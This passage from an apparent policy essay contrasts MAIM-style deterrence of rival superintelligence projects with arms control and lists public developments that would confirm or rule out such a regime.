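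Arms control also needs threats to enforce it, so threats alone do not distinguish it from deterrence. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that any treaty on superintelligence would be vulnerable because cheating could bring a tremendous advantage. He wants states to agree publicly that they should punish a defector enough to outweigh its gains.

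MAIM differs from arms control in what states expect to happen after a violation. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It protested, rather than attacking the radar, until Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Under MAIM, the other side would disable the offending project. A regime is still MAIM if states keep to its limits mainly because they expect sabotage otherwise. If they comply mainly because the limits suit them as long as others comply too, the regime is closer to arms control, even if each government keeps plans for sabotage in reserve.

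A real regime could easily combine these motives. But the more it depended on negotiated inspections and limits, the less it would support the claim that MAIM arises by default.

### Signs to watch for

Abecassis asks why states are not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress, and suggests working out in advance when they would start. Several public developments would be good evidence that a deterrence regime had formed:

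- A government tells a rival which AI research it would disable and what would keep a project safe, and the rival's officials show that they understood.
- A developer stops or changes a project, and documents or officials give the risk of foreign sabotage as a reason.
- American and Chinese developers let the other country check how much of their research people still direct, and both governments treat the results as a reason to leave projects alone.
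- A government objects to a rival's underground data centre, and the rival cancels it to avoid an attack.
- The victim of a maiming attack abandons the research that provoked it, when it could have moved the work elsewhere.

Other developments would rule the regime out, or make it much harder to build:

- Developers learn to spread frontier training over so many sites that no attack short of a major war could stop it.
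- Cyber defence becomes strong enough to keep foreign states out of laboratories and their suppliers, leaving only open attacks that governments are unwilling to make.
- A recursion turns out to need so few chips that rivals can't find it, or to move so fast that they can't respond.
- Many countries obtain models that can do AI research by themselves, so that disabling one project no longer prevents the outcome its rivals fear.
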